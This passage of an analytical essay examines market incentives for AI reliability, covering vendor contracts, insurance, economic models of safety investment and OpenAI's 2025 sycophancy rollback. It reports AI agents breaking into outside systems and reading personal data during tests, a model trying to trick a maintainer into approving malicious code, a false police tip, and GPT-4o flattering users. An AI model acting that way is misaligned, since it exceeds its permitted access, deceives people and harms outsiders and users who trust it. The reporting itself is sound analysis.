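Once the buyer knows what happened, the log can support a claim for a credit, a refund or an insurance payment. But a buyer who can prove that the model misread the policy 500 times may still have no claim against the lab if the contract doesn't provide for one. The evidence may help more at renewal, when the buyer can threaten to leave.

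*Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing* (Sweeney, 2026) advises businesses to settle in advance who is accountable when an agent acts, and to keep audit trails in-house. Otherwise, the vendor may control the best evidence against itself. Sweeney sells advice on adopting AI, but the conflict of interest she warns about is real.

European law will make some of these records compulsory. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that providers and users can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Providers and the organisations using these systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment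 and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Most customer-service assistants don't count as high-risk, so the retailer wouldn't have to log its refund answers even then. The logs the Act requires are also mainly for monitoring safety, so a company could comply and still lack the detail it needs to win a contract dispute.

### Paying for solved cases

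If vendors won't guarantee each answer, buyers can try to pay only for good ones. Customer support suits this because each conversation has a fairly clear purpose. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, charged $0.99 per resolution in 2025. Under its published definition, a conversation was resolved if the customer confirmed that the last AI answer was satisfactory or left without asking for more help. Intercom called the second kind an assumed resolution.

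This is better than paying for every attempt. The vendor earns nothing when a customer asks for a person, so it has a reason to fix the failures that lead to those requests. But customers who leave without saying anything more may have solved the problem, lost patience or believed a wrong answer, and the vendor earns $0.99 in each case.

Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 conversations. It solves 500, and 350 customers ask for a person. The other 150 leave with their problems unsolved. The table shows what the vendor earns after each of three possible changes:

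| Change | Solved | Unsolved, customer leaves | Passed to a person | Vendor is paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 500 | 150 | 350 | $643.50 |
| Solve 100 cases that went to a person | 600 | 150 | 250 | $742.50 |
| Solve 100 cases where the customer left | 600 | 50 | 350 | $643.50 |
| Make it harder to reach a person, so 100 more customers leave | 500 | 250 | 250 | $742.50 |

These numbers are invented, but the incentive follows from the definition. The vendor earns $99 more by solving cases that would have gone to a person, and the same $99 by hiding the button for reaching a person. It earns nothing extra by helping customers who would have left silently. If solving cases takes engineering work and hiding the button doesn't, hiding the button is more profitable.

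A careful vendor may still avoid the button trick, since the retailer could notice and cancel. The retailer can count how many customers contact it again within a week, through any channel, and refuse to pay for those cases. This count misses customers who gave up or never learned that the answer was wrong. To avoid paying for those cases too, the retailer would have to read a random sample of the assumed resolutions and pay only for the share that proved correct. In the first row, this check would cut the bill from $643.50 to $495, and the vendor would then earn $0.99 for each silent failure it repaired.

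The retailer may not want to check too closely whether problems were really resolved. Customers who wrongly believe they missed the refund deadline save it money, at least until they shop elsewhere. Under per-resolution pricing, the vendor and the retailer can therefore both benefit from an unsolved problem, while the customer who has the problem has no say in how the two companies define success.

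Sweeney favours hybrid contracts, which cover the vendor's costs and tie the rest of its payment to results that both sides agree on in advance. She also recommends measuring a baseline before launch, because without one the retailer can't know how many cases its staff would have solved anyway. Strauss (2026), in *Enterprise AI has a trust problem*, goes further and calls for contracts that guarantee the output itself.

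### Insurance and its exclusions

A business that can't make its supplier pay may try to insure the loss. Ordinary policies often don't mention AI, so a business can argue that they cover it. But in January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

Those policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and claims such as defamation. A bad refund promise would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a company's services. W. R. Berkley, another American insurer, has drafted a broad AI exclusion for that kind of policy too. Some insurers may still cover AI claims, so a business has to check its own policy.

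Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The Financial Times reported in 2025 on a policy from Armilla, a start-up that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy can pay out when a system performs worse than when the insurer assessed it, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This suits a business worried about a model update. But a chatbot that was right 85% of the time from the start would not trigger such a payment, however much its errors cost.

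Insurance could also encourage companies to fix failures, since insurers lose money when failures are common. Trout says insurers can charge riskier customers more, monitor them, leave them with part of each loss and refuse cover unless they follow safety practices. But an insured company has less reason to take care because someone else pays (moral hazard). Trout notes that critics have found insurers that encouraged box-checking or helped customers avoid liability by hiding information.

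He expects insurance to make companies only slightly more careful about small risks and product accidents, where customers and courts already put pressure on them. He thinks it could help more with catastrophes, where that pressure is weak. For everyday errors such as the coat, insurance would mainly spread the cost. But the pressure is also weak for everyday errors that nobody notices, and the standard contracts remove much of the lab's liability to its business customers. An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure by testing a random sample of refund answers, but the premium on a small policy may not pay for the testing.

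### Leaving and renewing

A business that can't claim damages can still end its contract. Under Anthropic's standard terms, customers may do so at any time, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. OpenAI's customers can have less freedom to leave if they committed to a minimum spend. Fees are generally non-refundable, and ConductAtlas confirms that this is still true of the current agreement.

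OpenAI lets customers leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do. They must give 30 days' written notice within five business days after OpenAI notifies them. A customer that discovers a decline in accuracy for itself can't use this right, because it depends on OpenAI's notification. Under the May 2025 version of the contract, OpenAI could also demand any unpaid minimum spending at once from a customer that left, unless the customer terminated "for cause". It is unclear whether leaving over a bad update would qualify.

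Five business days is also little time to test an alternative. A new model may interpret the same instructions differently, so the buyer has to rerun its tests, revise its prompts and perhaps retrain staff. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that only 11% of the companies it surveyed had changed model suppliers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. That survey is old for this market, and the OpenRouter data above suggest that spending can move quickly. Companies can also move part of their work to another lab without ending a contract, which a count of companies that changed suppliers would miss.

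*It's Contract Renewal Season, But Some Customers Aren't Biting* (Palazzolo, November 2026) reported that many large customers were renegotiating their annual contracts with model developers. Software sellers traditionally use renewals to persuade customers to commit to spending more. When customers resist, a lab has a reason to listen, but their resistance doesn't show what they want, which might be fewer errors, a lower price or the freedom to use several models.

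The evidence about price is mostly general. Sweeney warns that introductory prices can rise unexpectedly at renewal and advises buyers to get price caps in writing. On reliability, the Uptime Institute suggests that differences in availability may affect which platform a business chooses and that outages may slow the adoption of AI for critical work. Neither source identifies customers that left. If Brockman's explanation is right, the best-documented shift, from Anthropic towards OpenAI during 2026, had more to do with capability than with price or reliability in the narrow sense.

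Net revenue retention doesn't show whether a lab is losing customers over failures, either. Suppose ten customers each spent $100 last year. Two leave because the model keeps failing, and the other eight each increase their spending to $1,125. The lab's net revenue retention is still 900%, the same as Anthropic's.

Price and reliability are also hard to separate because failed attempts cost money. If one model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, each success costs $1.25. A rival that charges $0.60 and succeeds 40% of the time costs $1.50 per success, before the buyer pays staff to find the failures. A buyer that drops the second model as "too expensive" is dropping it because it fails too often. The lab could learn this by asking the customer whether it would have stayed for a discount, or for a higher success rate at the old price.

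## How much repair does business demand pay for?

A business that can't recover its losses from the lab still has a reason to want fewer failures, because it bears those losses itself. It may spend its own money making the AI more reliable, and it may pay more for a model that needs less of this work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates how much repair these two motives produce. The paper is theoretical and uses no data from real companies, but it shows the conditions under which business demand leads to repair.

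### What an accident costs

Tsoy's model has one AI provider and several firms that compete with each other, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers or a regulator fines it. The provider loses nothing directly. Tsoy calls these failures accidents. The companies act in four steps:

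1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell.

The firm's cost for each unit it sells, such as a booking, is:

c = a + b/n^β

- *n* is the amount of safety training behind the firm's AI, measured in training examples.
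- *b* is the accident penalty, the part of the cost that training can reduce.
- *β* sets how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases. If β = 1, twice as many examples mean half as many accidents.
- *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect training, including any accidents that training can't prevent.

The firm keeps adding examples until the next one would cost more than it saves. Tsoy shows that it stops at:

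k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here *k_m* is the firm's target for *n*, and *λ* is the price of one example. *A* is the profit the firm loses for each dollar added to its cost per unit. *A* is higher when the firm sells more, because the added cost applies to more units.

If β = 1 and bA/λ = 10,000, the target is the square root of 10,000, or 100 examples. At $10 per example, the firm spends $1,000 on training and still loses $1,000 to accidents that more training could have prevented. With 50 examples, one more would save about $40, so the firm would keep training. With 200, one more would save only $2.50, less than its $10 cost.

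If a regulator doubles the fines and the accident penalty *b* doubles with them, the target rises to about 141 and preventable accidents fall by about 29%. The drop is less than half because each further example prevents fewer accidents than the last. *b* would have to quadruple to halve preventable accidents. If training works more slowly, with β = 0.5, doubling the penalty cuts accidents by only 21%.

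### Who pays for the training?

The provider can do part of this training itself, which helps every firm at once. But its general examples are less useful to a travel agency than examples from the agency's own conversations. If the agency would otherwise collect 100 examples and the provider's training is worth 30 of them, the agency collects only 70. Until the provider's training is worth more than 100, it reduces the agency's costs but doesn't change the accident rate.

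A safer model saves each firm money, so the firm will pay a higher negotiated fee for it. The provider invests in safety to earn that higher fee, but it may invest too little because it receives only part of the saving.

Suppose that 20 firms use the model and the provider captures half of each firm's gain. Its examples also cost $10, and their worth to each firm is the square root of their number, so 100 examples spare each firm from collecting 10. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Tsoy's formulas:

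| Provider's examples | Cost to the provider | Saving for all 20 firms | Provider's half | Provider's gain |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | $250 | $1,000 | $500 | $250 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

The provider profits most with 25 examples, but 100 would produce the largest combined gain for the provider and the firms. Going from 25 to 100 costs the provider $750 and saves the firms $1,000, of which the provider would receive only $500. The firms would gain by jointly paying for the extra work, but each negotiates separately, after the provider has chosen its investment.

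Here the underinvestment wastes $250 but causes no extra accidents, since every firm still reaches its target of 100. It does cause extra accidents when a provider has so many customers that it does all the training itself. With 3,200 firms that hardly compete with each other, and the other numbers unchanged, the provider's training would be worth 200 examples to each firm, and the firms would add nothing. The best level for all of them together would be about 252, and accidents would be 26% more common at 200 than at that level. Labs with thousands of business customers may be in this position, at least for failures that most of their customers share, such as invented citations.

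The negotiation also makes liability caps look less important. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moved part of the existing accident costs from firms to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and safety wouldn't change. New liability for losses that neither side was paying before would increase safety investment if training could prevent most of the accidents. But this result assumes that each firm negotiates its fee and knows what accidents cost. Many businesses accept standard terms and often don't know how many accidents they have.

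Competition between the firms has the opposite effect, leading each to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. An agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its costs and takes sales from its rivals, but it doesn't count the profits they lose. Tsoy measures how similar the firms' products are on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 firms and a similarity of 0.5, the industry would earn most if each firm aimed for about 37 examples instead of 100.

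The other 63 can still be worthwhile, because safer AI also lowers prices. Including consumers' gains from lower prices in Tsoy's formula puts the best level at about 92. More competitors don't always mean more safety. As their number grows, each firm sells less and has less profit to protect, so it sets a lower safety target.

Fees also affect how much the provider invests. Under Tsoy's subscription, the firm pays the cost of running the model plus a fixed amount. A per-token fee instead adds the provider's profit to the price of each use. This makes every sale more expensive for the firm, so it sells less and loses market share to its rivals. In the 20-firm example, each dollar of profit the provider takes through per-token fees costs the firm about $1.28. That leaves less for the two sides to share, and the provider collects about 15 examples instead of 25.

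Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from fees based on use, which in Tsoy's model is the weaker arrangement for safety.

### When a minimum standard lowers safety

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard either helps or does nothing, unless it is so strict that companies give up on the AI. If the firms already aim for a safety level of 100, a rule that requires 80 has no effect, and a rule that requires 150 makes accidents rarer. But Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a weak standard can make a product less safe than it would be without one.

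The model has one general provider and one specialist that adapts the technology for a particular use. The provider sets an initial level of safety, and the specialist then raises it. Revenue is proportional to the final level, while each side's cost is proportional to the square of what it adds. In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, each side adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5.

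Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The provider knows that the specialist must now make up any shortfall, so it stops investing. The specialist then provides all the safety, and the level falls to 0.49. The provider's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005. Without the rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the provider does, so the provider loses revenue if it cuts its own investment.

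The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that in their model some weak standard for the specialist will reduce safety however the two sides split the revenue, as long as both get a share.

Setting standards for both sides works much better. If the provider has to reach 0.5 and the specialist has to reach 1, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25. Both sides would have preferred this outcome from the start, but without the rule the specialist would have been tempted to invest less once the provider had done its part.

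The two papers disagree because their client firms respond differently when the provider cuts back. Tsoy's firms aim for a fixed total and fill the gap themselves, so a weak rule has no effect. The specialist in the other paper adds the same amount however much the provider does, until a rule forces it to add more. Neither paper tests which response is more common among real companies.

The same problem could arise without a regulator. When a software vendor's contract sets a minimum accuracy target, the target binds the vendor but not the lab that supplies the model. If such contracts became common and the lab could rely on vendors to make up any shortfall in accuracy, it would have less reason to improve the model.

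### Accidents that nobody charges for

Tsoy assumes that accidents cost the firm money in proportion to how often they happen, which requires someone to notice them. If customers and regulators notice only a quarter of the accident costs and make the firm pay for that quarter, the effective penalty falls to a quarter of *b*. The paper doesn't work through this case, but under its formula the firm's target would drop from 100 to 50 and accidents would double.

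The firm now spends $500 on training and $500 on accidents, down from $1,000 on each. It would therefore pay up to $1,000 for a change that hid three-quarters of its accident costs, as much as it used to spend on preventing accidents. Tsoy's firms can't buy such a change, but real ones can, and a later section covers the economics of hiding a product's faults.

Containment can weaken the incentive too. If staff approval halves the average cost of an accident, the target falls from 100 to about 71. The AI then makes about 41% more mistakes, although their total cost still falls.

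Several other assumptions affect how far the results apply:

- **All firms are alike.** When Tsoy relaxes this, each firm gets its own target. If accidents cost a bank four times as much as in the earlier example, it aims for 200. A game studio with a quarter of the cost aims for 50. A provider that does all the training gives more weight to customers with costly accidents and large sales. A failure that mainly affects small businesses may therefore get little attention.
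- **Safety never makes the AI less useful.** Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress against less constrained rivals. If customers leave for a more capable model, the provider loses more from safety work than the price of the training examples.
- **Switching providers is costly.** Tsoy argues that rival providers would lower fees without changing safety investment, but only if something keeps customers from switching freely. Otherwise, providers would cut prices until none could recover its investment. The rapid shift in business spending from Anthropic to OpenAI during 2026 suggests that some customers can move quite easily.
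- **There are no catastrophes.** Tsoy restricts the model to smaller errors that become steadily rarer with training. A firm can't lose more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost others far more than that.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

Even if a firm noticed every accident, it would have little financial reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Tsoy extends the model to include harm to consumers that fines don't cover. Suppose this harm is three times what accidents cost the firms, and enough training could prevent nearly all of it. In the 20-firm example, the firms still aim for 100 training examples, but the best level for society rises from 92 to about 179.

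Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about the whole industry in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is widely spread, delayed or difficult to trace. Their example is AI used to make sexual images of someone without consent. The person in the images suffers the harm but has no part in the sale. That person could sue, but Bengio and colleagues note that such harm is often hard to trace to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the app and the user. A lab that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

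Tsoy relies on client firms to make up for what the provider leaves out. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 international experts, concludes that action by these firms or by users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. For most risks, the experts gave primary responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other standard-setters. This is expert judgement rather than a measurement, and it concerns larger dangers than a chatbot's bad legal advice. Still, it suggests that the firms' own training is least useful where the harm is greatest.

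In 2026, AI agents harmed outsiders before any customer was involved. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. They also got into accounts on four other online services, which OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two days later, *Anthropic says its AI models also hacked three organizations on their own* (Moon, 2026) reported a similar admission from Anthropic.

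iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* reports that OpenAI apologised to Australia in September because its agents had accessed four government websites, including a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agents reached anyone's medical or criminal records. In October, India's cybersecurity agency said that agents from several labs had read personal data and confidential business records at Indian organisations.

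Some incidents affected, or could have affected, particular people. The Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model tried to trick a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

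We don't know which of these organisations, if any, were customers of the lab whose agents entered their systems. Even if some were, they weren't harmed as customers. The agents were carrying out tests and training tasks rather than work for a customer, so there was no purchase to refund and no missed service target. The people whose records the agents read in India may never have used the labs' products.

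Labs still had reasons to respond. After the false police tip, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely, which would be a repair if it works. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to the Associated Press, but a delay alone contains the problem without fixing it. Fear of regulation, bad publicity and staff concerns may all have contributed to these decisions, and they are hard to separate from commercial motives.

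Business demand may also protect outsiders indirectly. A company that gives an agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its permissions, and an agent that ignores limits during a test may also ignore them at work. But the company's interests can differ from the outsider's. If an agent finishes a market report faster by reading another firm's confidential files, the company may see only a good report.

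The outsider may not notice the failure either. None of the affected Indian organisations detected the intrusions themselves, according to Geo News' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt* (2026). The AI companies voluntarily reported every case to the authorities, so a lab that kept quiet might have faced no consequences.

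## What did engagement metrics reward at ChatGPT?

Most ChatGPT users have no contract to renew, so OpenAI judges a new version partly by how users rate its answers and how often they return. In April 2025, a version of GPT-4o scored well on both measures but flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### How return visits became a goal

OpenAI began tracking use closely in early 2023, when it hired an audience-measurement company to count how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, said this was controversial because colleagues cared more about impressive research than about whether people used it. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). This New York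 Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous.

Some staff already knew that return visits could be a bad sign. In 2020, they had argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's API to provide AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the model sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance on suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told the newspaper that OpenAI had foreseen some of the later harm to ChatGPT's users.

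### How ratings change a model

ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). These signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the final model.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose that a user asks whether to open a café that serves soggy cereal. A candid answer scores 0.8 on quality and 0.4 on expected user ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on user ratings, each answer's total is:

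(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × rating

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training rewards the candid answer until the weight passes 37.5%, then flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the actual weights, but it describes the same kind of shift. It believes that the update's changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

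Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' ratings and used its predictions as the reward. If so, the tastes of users who rate answers would shape the answers everyone gets. Lambert, who writes about how labs train language models, wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. He also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone rating answers to another person's prompt has less reason to enjoy praise meant for that person.

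OpenAI had used customers' preferences in training before April. ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred, people who worked on the model told the Wall Street Journal. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces the newspaper's report. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors pick the better of two models' answers. One person described the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

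This is good evidence that popularity can rise without much gain in ability. It doesn't prove that users rewarded flattery, because they may have liked clearer writing or a warmer tone, both of which they can judge for themselves.

### How an A/B test picks a winner

A reward signal changes a model during training, while an A/B test helps the company choose among finished models. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested them on some users. Users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

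A higher return rate doesn't show why users came back. For example, two candidate models might each be tested on 10,000 people. Both are better at maths than the current model, and that improvement brings back 100 more people the next day. One also flatters its users, and the flattery brings back another 200. The flattering model wins by 200 users, and anyone who looks only at the return rate will conclude that it is more useful.

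Rare harm is even harder to detect. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not ChatGPT had contributed. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users. If a new model doubled that number to 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, and OpenAI would see it only if it looked for those signs. A distressed user who returned every day would still raise the new model's engagement score.

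### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI also had experienced staff do a "vibe check" on each new model by talking to it before launch. A member of the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off. HH did too much to prolong conversations and gave users exaggerated approval.

OpenAI launched it anyway, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One user asked, as a joke, about a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

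By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. This left the model itself unchanged. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which implied that the previous version, GG, released in late March, was too sycophantic as well. But GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. The rollback therefore removed the sycophancy that HH had added but left some of the earlier sycophancy in place.

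Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was live for less than a week, so it can't explain crises that continued through the spring and summer. We also don't know how many of these people would have become ill without ChatGPT.

OpenAI has publicly confirmed much of this story, but some important details come only from employees whom the newspapers did not name:

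| | What OpenAI said publicly | What unnamed employees told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return daily |
| Staff doubts | Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | The Model Behavior team said that HH felt off and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
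| Use of ratings | A new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably added to the problem | GPT-4o had already learned from users' choices on a large scale, and some staff had warned against overusing them |

The accounts differ most on whether staff identified the problem before launch. Both could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal test, or if testers described flattery as a matter of tone. More importantly, OpenAI admits that it launched the update because of positive signals from users, despite its testers' doubts, and calls this "the wrong call".

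OpenAI admits that its launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though avoiding sycophancy was one of its published guidelines for the model. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

Lambert argues that the episode was a training and evaluation error rather than an attempt to keep people hooked. He says the people who train models' behaviour at the leading labs aren't thinking about retention. That may be true, but others at OpenAI were thinking about it. The Journal reported that internal dashboards showed how much GPT-4o added to daily user numbers, and that OpenAI promoted the figures at company meetings. If one team trains a model to earn good ratings and another picks the version with the best return rate, the model can end up flattering users even though neither team wanted it to.

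The backlash also suggests that consumers don't always reward flattery. Users in the A/B test liked HH, but many of those who spoke up after launch hated it. These may have been different people. The difference may also be partly that testers saw only praise for their own ideas, while users after launch could compare examples and see ChatGPT praising everyone. Their complaints got HH withdrawn within days, even though most of them could not have claimed a refund. But the complaints worked because the flattery had become absurd, and GG's milder flattery remained in the default model for months.

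### What the wellbeing studies found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied heavy ChatGPT use in late 2024, before the April update. In mid-November they offered users a short survey and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from power users, who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day, and 2,333 came from randomly selected voice users.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that power users and the comparison group gave broadly similar survey answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group did. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about ChatGPT may have been more likely to respond.

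The researchers also used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as affection or requests for support, in voice conversations. Most of the approximately 6,000 power users showed any given cue rarely or never, but for a small number, some cues appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would hide this group, as would an A/B test.

In the second study, researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of them completed the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

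Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, found that people with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms other parts of life. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for people's starting scores.

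That doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm, because the researchers did not randomly assign how long each person used ChatGPT. People who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more. The correlation between total use and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.217, so differences in use account for less than 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.047).

The experiment is more informative about design, because the researchers assigned it at random. At the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text, so engagement and harm did not simply rise together. However, people with voice spent longer talking, and the voice itself may have caused this. Comparing people at equal use leaves out any effect of that extra time. Some of the advantage also disappeared with heavier use.

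The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't tell whether an overall fall in both loneliness and socialising came from ChatGPT or from something else, such as the holidays. About 61% of those recruited did not complete the study, and the results rely on participants' self-reports. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* cautions that neither study had been peer reviewed when it was published.

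The experiment also has limits as a test of OpenAI's chosen metric. The researchers asked everyone to use ChatGPT every day, so it can't show whether people who choose to return daily are worse off. It did find a warning sign in the number of minutes people spent on ChatGPT, but OpenAI says it does not use time spent to measure success.

### OpenAI's defence of its metrics

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do, and that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also introduced reminders to take breaks during long sessions. But it still tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

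This defence is reasonable for many tasks. A student who gets wrong answers to her maths homework will eventually notice and may leave, so return visits reward the lab for accuracy. But when someone wants reassurance, return visits are a poor guide, because a soothing answer can bring that person back whether or not it helps. OpenAI would need to separate the two cases, which it can't do with a return rate alone.

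The company also changed how it uses ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that users later regret, but it won't help when they never discover that the advice was bad, or when they remain happy with an assistant that is gradually replacing their friends.

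OpenAI's most important promise was that its safety review would formally consider hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. It had previously used tests of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches on staff judgement, even when A/B tests looked good. If this rule had been in force in April, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH's launch.

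Public evidence only partly shows whether OpenAI kept this promise. OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 over safety concerns, but that doesn't show it would hold back a model for flattery that users enjoy. The Journal reported that in December 2025, executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2. It didn't say those employees were worried about the model's behaviour, so the report doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI may also have blocked launches that outsiders never heard about, since rejected candidates rarely become public.

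### Code Orange and code red

OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal alarm, in the spring of 2025 to deal with sycophancy, according to the Journal. In October, Turley declared a second one because of competition. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by year's end.

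By then, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less agreeable, and some users complained that it was cold. Altman said in mid-October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues, so ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Users could choose from several personalities, which could be an improvement for someone who only wants a warmer tone. But someone who wants agreement may choose the personality that seems most likely to provide it.

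On 1 December, Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT in a "code red" memo to staff and delayed other projects, including advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He wanted to do this through "better use of user signals", Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. As an example, he wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. He also wanted more personalisation, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and sometimes copy the user's tone.

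With the memo, OpenAI returned to a source of training data that had contributed to the April failure, though it may not have used it in the same way. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, to make ChatGPT warmer without making it overly agreeable. It also said that in October it had achieved a 65% reduction in responses that didn't fully comply with its mental health guidelines. Brad Lightcap described the code red as a standard way for a business to sharpen its focus, according to Fortune (2025). User signals can help a business do that, since a thumbs-down often identifies a real fault. The danger depends on how much weight these signals get and what can overrule them, and the reports don't describe how OpenAI changed either after the memo.

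ChatGPT missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and OpenAI was still struggling to keep subscribers from cancelling, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### What advertising adds

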